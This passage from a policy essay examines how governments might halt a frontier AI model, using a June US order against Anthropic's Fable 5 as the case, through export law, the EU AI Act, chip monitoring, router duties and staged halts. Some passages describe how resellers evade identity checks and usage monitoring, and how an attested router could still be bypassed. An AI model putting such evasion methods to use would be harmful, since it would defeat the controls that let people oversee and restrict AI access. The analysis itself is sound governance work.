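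Whom a letter binds would matter more for an open-weight model. Its hosts don't need a contract with the lab, so a letter to the lab alone wouldn't stop them. BIS would have to write to each host or publish a general notice, and even then it might lack the authority, because the export rules exempt software that is already in wide circulation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for its own models. A model whose weights anyone can download fits the exemption much better.

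It is also unclear whether export law covers access to a model. Inside the United States, the rules apply when a company releases technology or source code to a foreign national. As Harvard Law Review points out, a Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's code or weights, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from it.

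A narrower theory might work better for the government. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that an answer containing information needed to develop a controlled cyberweapon could arguably count as controlled technology. This would more easily justify blocking certain answers than blocking every foreign user. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and no court seems to have settled the question.

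### American powers over remote access

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use of American goods, software or technology that could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*

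The Senate version is narrower. Senator McCormick's office (2025) says it covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who reach items on Commerce's control list through cloud infrastructure, such as servers and storage. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, recommends defining that infrastructure more broadly. Even a broader definition might not cover Claude, because the control list has no category for model weights. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era rule that would have created one.

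BIS has restricted remote access to advanced chips but not to AI models. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

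Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the new rule as narrowing that position. The rule applies above a threshold of 12 million in BIS's unit of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. That many chips could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, so a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power abroad to serve a fair number of customers.

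BIS mainly wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips in other countries. If it succeeds, good open-weight models may appear more slowly. The rule does not stop an American application from falling back to an open-weight model that already exists.

### Halting several labs at once

Model fallback fails only when the substitute models stop too, so a government that wants to prevent fallback has to deal with more than one lab.

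Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request, under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Provider" in the Act usually means the lab. The Commission could send requests to several labs on the same day, but it would need grounds for each. It does not seem to have used the power yet.

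If a lab withdrew a closed-weight model from the EU at every host, European customers could not switch to another host to keep using it. The model would still run elsewhere, so some could get access through resellers. With an open-weight model, a request to the lab would not bind the other hosts. A company that only hosts another lab's model is probably not its provider under the Act, so the Commission might need some other power to stop it. Even then, hosts with no European business would have little reason to comply.

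In the United States, BIS could send the same letter to several labs at once, but in June it sent none to Anthropic's rivals. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him, and whether he planned to send equivalent letters to their developers. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, lists all their questions. Rozenshtein mentions reports that the government had no such plans.

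A joint order to American labs would have removed GPT-5.5 as a substitute for Fable 5, but not Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model that found the same software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. Customers who lost every American closed-weight model today could also move to open-weight models that are some months behind.

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as equipment that officials can track by serial number. This claim is too strong for closed-weight models, because Anthropic's control of the weights was enough to remove Fable 5 from every host within hours. The argument seems right for open-weight models, where the obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips.

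The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, focuses its proposal on chips. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban very large training runs. Members would have to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility open to monitoring.

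MIRI's draft would stop labs from training more powerful models but preserve access to current AI applications. Customers could therefore keep switching among existing models without defeating its purpose. If members later decided to stop some existing models too, the draft's monitoring would help them enforce that decision on large hosts, whether the weights were open or closed.

Small hosts would be harder to reach. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a host using those chips would have to run it at a monitored site. A host using newer chips with more memory might stay under the limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs only one H100, so anyone could run it outside the monitoring system. The plan also needs most countries with many chips to cooperate, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist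 yet.

### Duties on routers, hosts and resellers

A government could also regulate the companies that pass requests along. The table sets out the main options.

| Duty | What it would hinder | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers' identities | Resale, and barred customers who move to another host | Forged, borrowed or purchased identities |
| Ban unauthorised resale | Resellers inside the country | Resellers abroad |
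| Keep records of usage | Large-scale resale through registered companies | Traffic through services that keep no records |
| Follow a shared list of halted models, and never select them as a fallback | Failover to hosts that still run a halted open-weight model | Renamed copies, models run privately, and every model not on the list |

A shared list would add little for a closed-weight model that its lab has withdrawn everywhere, though routers could use it to return the same error to every customer, which they failed to do in June. The list would help more with an open-weight model, because without it a router could send requests to any host that ignored the halt. But anyone can rename an open-weight model or train it a little more, and a list of names would miss the copy. Auditors could look for copies with tests like those they use on resellers, although those tests sometimes confuse related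 models.

A list would also have to cover the indirect ways of requesting a model. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their software for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that still pointed to the suspended models. Some applications automatically adopt a lab's newest model, so a company might be using that model without having chosen it. The law firm also suggested recording when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one. If routers had to publish totals for these replacements, a government could see where displaced traffic went, which nobody could establish after June.

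To reduce total AI use, a government would need more than a list. Limiting how many requests the remaining labs and hosts may answer would work better than forbidding automatic fallback completely, because developers would respond to a ban by switching by hand.

Some proposals are much weaker. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 26 June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. An honest company might welcome the bill's legal protection, but a reseller that profits from the misuse has no reason to report it.

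### Whether identity checks are worth evading

The main objection to identity checks comes from Qian, who argues that every barrier American labs have put up has created a market for getting past it. Some businesses supply foreign phone numbers for registration. Others can forge documents with AI or recruit people in poorer countries to complete the check in person. Qian compares this with an earlier black market in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for less than $30 each. People who complete checks for others may later take the blame for frauds committed in their names.

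Identity checks still raise the cost of evasion, as Qian accepts, and quick bans raise it much further. Suppose a reseller pays $30 for a verified identity and $200 for a monthly subscription. If the account survives the month, the identity adds 15% to the reseller's cost. If Anthropic closes an account every week without a refund, the reseller needs four identities and four subscriptions, and pays $920 a month instead of $200. A transfer station that charged 14% of the official price before the checks would have to charge about 64% to cover the same proportional increase.

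At 64%, customers who are allowed to buy from Anthropic would have much less reason to accept a reseller's risks, and some barred customers would give up or choose a cheaper model. That would be a success for a government trying to reduce total use, or to slow down a rival lab that needs millions of answers for distillation. It would do little for a government trying to stop a single attacker from getting help with a biological weapon, because the attacker would need few requests and could afford to pay several times the price.

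Usage records have a similar weakness. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, according to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. A reseller mixes many people's requests in each account and can spread one person's requests over several accounts. Anthropic can still identify a reseller's account but may not notice that one of the reseller's customers is planning something harmful.

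### What an attested router can prove

Rules for routers are hard to enforce, partly because outsiders can't see what software a router is running. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a partial solution called AEGIS, which runs the router's message-handling code inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware produces and signs a fingerprint of the program in the enclave. The customer's software sends the request only if this matches the fingerprint of code that someone has inspected.

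The enclave passes each request unchanged to one of the addresses fixed in the inspected code, and returns the answer unchanged. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack the researchers tried, including altered commands and credential theft, and added about six milliseconds to each request. The protected path has only 851 lines of code, so inspecting it is realistic. When the researchers planted ten faults for two AI coding agents to find, one agent found eight and the other found all ten.

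An attested router such as AEGIS would make it much harder for an operator to swap models without telling the customer, because the name of the requested model reaches the lab unchanged. It cannot prove that the lab runs the right model, since AEGIS assumes that the lab is honest. It also cannot prove who the customer is or whether the operator obtained its accounts lawfully. The operator still chooses, outside the enclave, which account to use for each request. A reseller with stolen keys could therefore adopt AEGIS and offer barred customers a safer service than they get now.

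A regulator could adapt the AEGIS design by requiring code that refuses requests for any model on a shared list. Inspectors could then confirm that a router follows the list without reading anyone's messages. The operator would still receive token counts, enough to measure how traffic moved after a halt. But AEGIS has no such list, and nothing would stop an operator from running an ordinary router next to the attested one. Labs couldn't easily refuse the ordinary router's traffic, because a request through AEGIS looks the same to them as any other.

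### The case for keeping failover

These measures could also weaken protection against ordinary failures. When a hospital's software loses access to its model, it can't detect whether the cause is a broken data centre or a government order, and for most outages the right response is to switch within seconds. Requiring routers to establish the cause first would delay every switch. The four members of Congress told Lutnick that businesses, public agencies and researchers had come to rely on advanced models, and listed health care and critical infrastructure among the fields affected. They didn't cite a hospital that the June order had harmed, but the models had been out for only three days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) does report that the abrupt loss weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

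Failover also protects customers from arbitrary orders, and the June case is the critics' best evidence for this. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Rozenshtein calls it a "standardless export letter" based on disputed facts, sent while the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court.

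The government's supporters give a different account. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown that Fable 5 could help produce a working cyberweapon, and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company asks for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

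Customers' ability to move to a rival within minutes is valuable if officials sometimes halt the wrong model or favour one company over another. It also lets them leave a lab that raises its prices or lets its service decline. A list that every router had to obey would give officials more power over both the labs and their customers, so it would need stronger legal protections than the June order had.

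This is a strong argument against banning all fallback, which would cut off the hospital along with everyone else. It is a much weaker argument against blocking only a list of dangerous models. If Fable 5 had been on such a list in June, its users could still have moved to Opus 4.8.

### Exempting some users, or halting in stages

A halt could exempt essential users. In one real example, on 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. Anthropic then only had to recognise each organisation's account instead of checking every user's nationality.

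The exemption came two weeks after the halt and covered a model that few organisations had ever been able to use. A hospital would need its exemption on the first day of a halt, so somebody would have to draw up a list of exempt organisations in advance. Every exempt account would become a target for thieves and resellers, and it would be hard to police the accounts of every hospital, power company and emergency service in a country.

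A staged halt would give customers time to prepare, as the Pentagon had when it removed Claude. If a whole lab were halted, each stage could move only as many requests as other providers had room for, with hospitals moving last. In the earlier example, the halted lab handled 30 of every 100 requests, and its rivals had room for 7 more. If the lab gave up 7 at a time, and its rivals rented the chips this freed before the next stage, the move would take five stages and no customer would have to lose service.

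Delaying a halt could also lead people to rush to misuse the model before it closed, and let a rival lab collect more of its answers for distillation. The halt would have to be immediate if the model gave real help with building a weapon, but could take months if a government were trying to slow job losses.

Nobody seems to have tested a staged halt of a lab, a shared list of halted models or priority access for essential services. A small trial would be fairly cheap. For an hour, a lab could return its withdrawal error to customers who had agreed to take part. Routers could meanwhile count how many requests reached another model, how many failed, and how many reached the halted model by a route the lab had missed.
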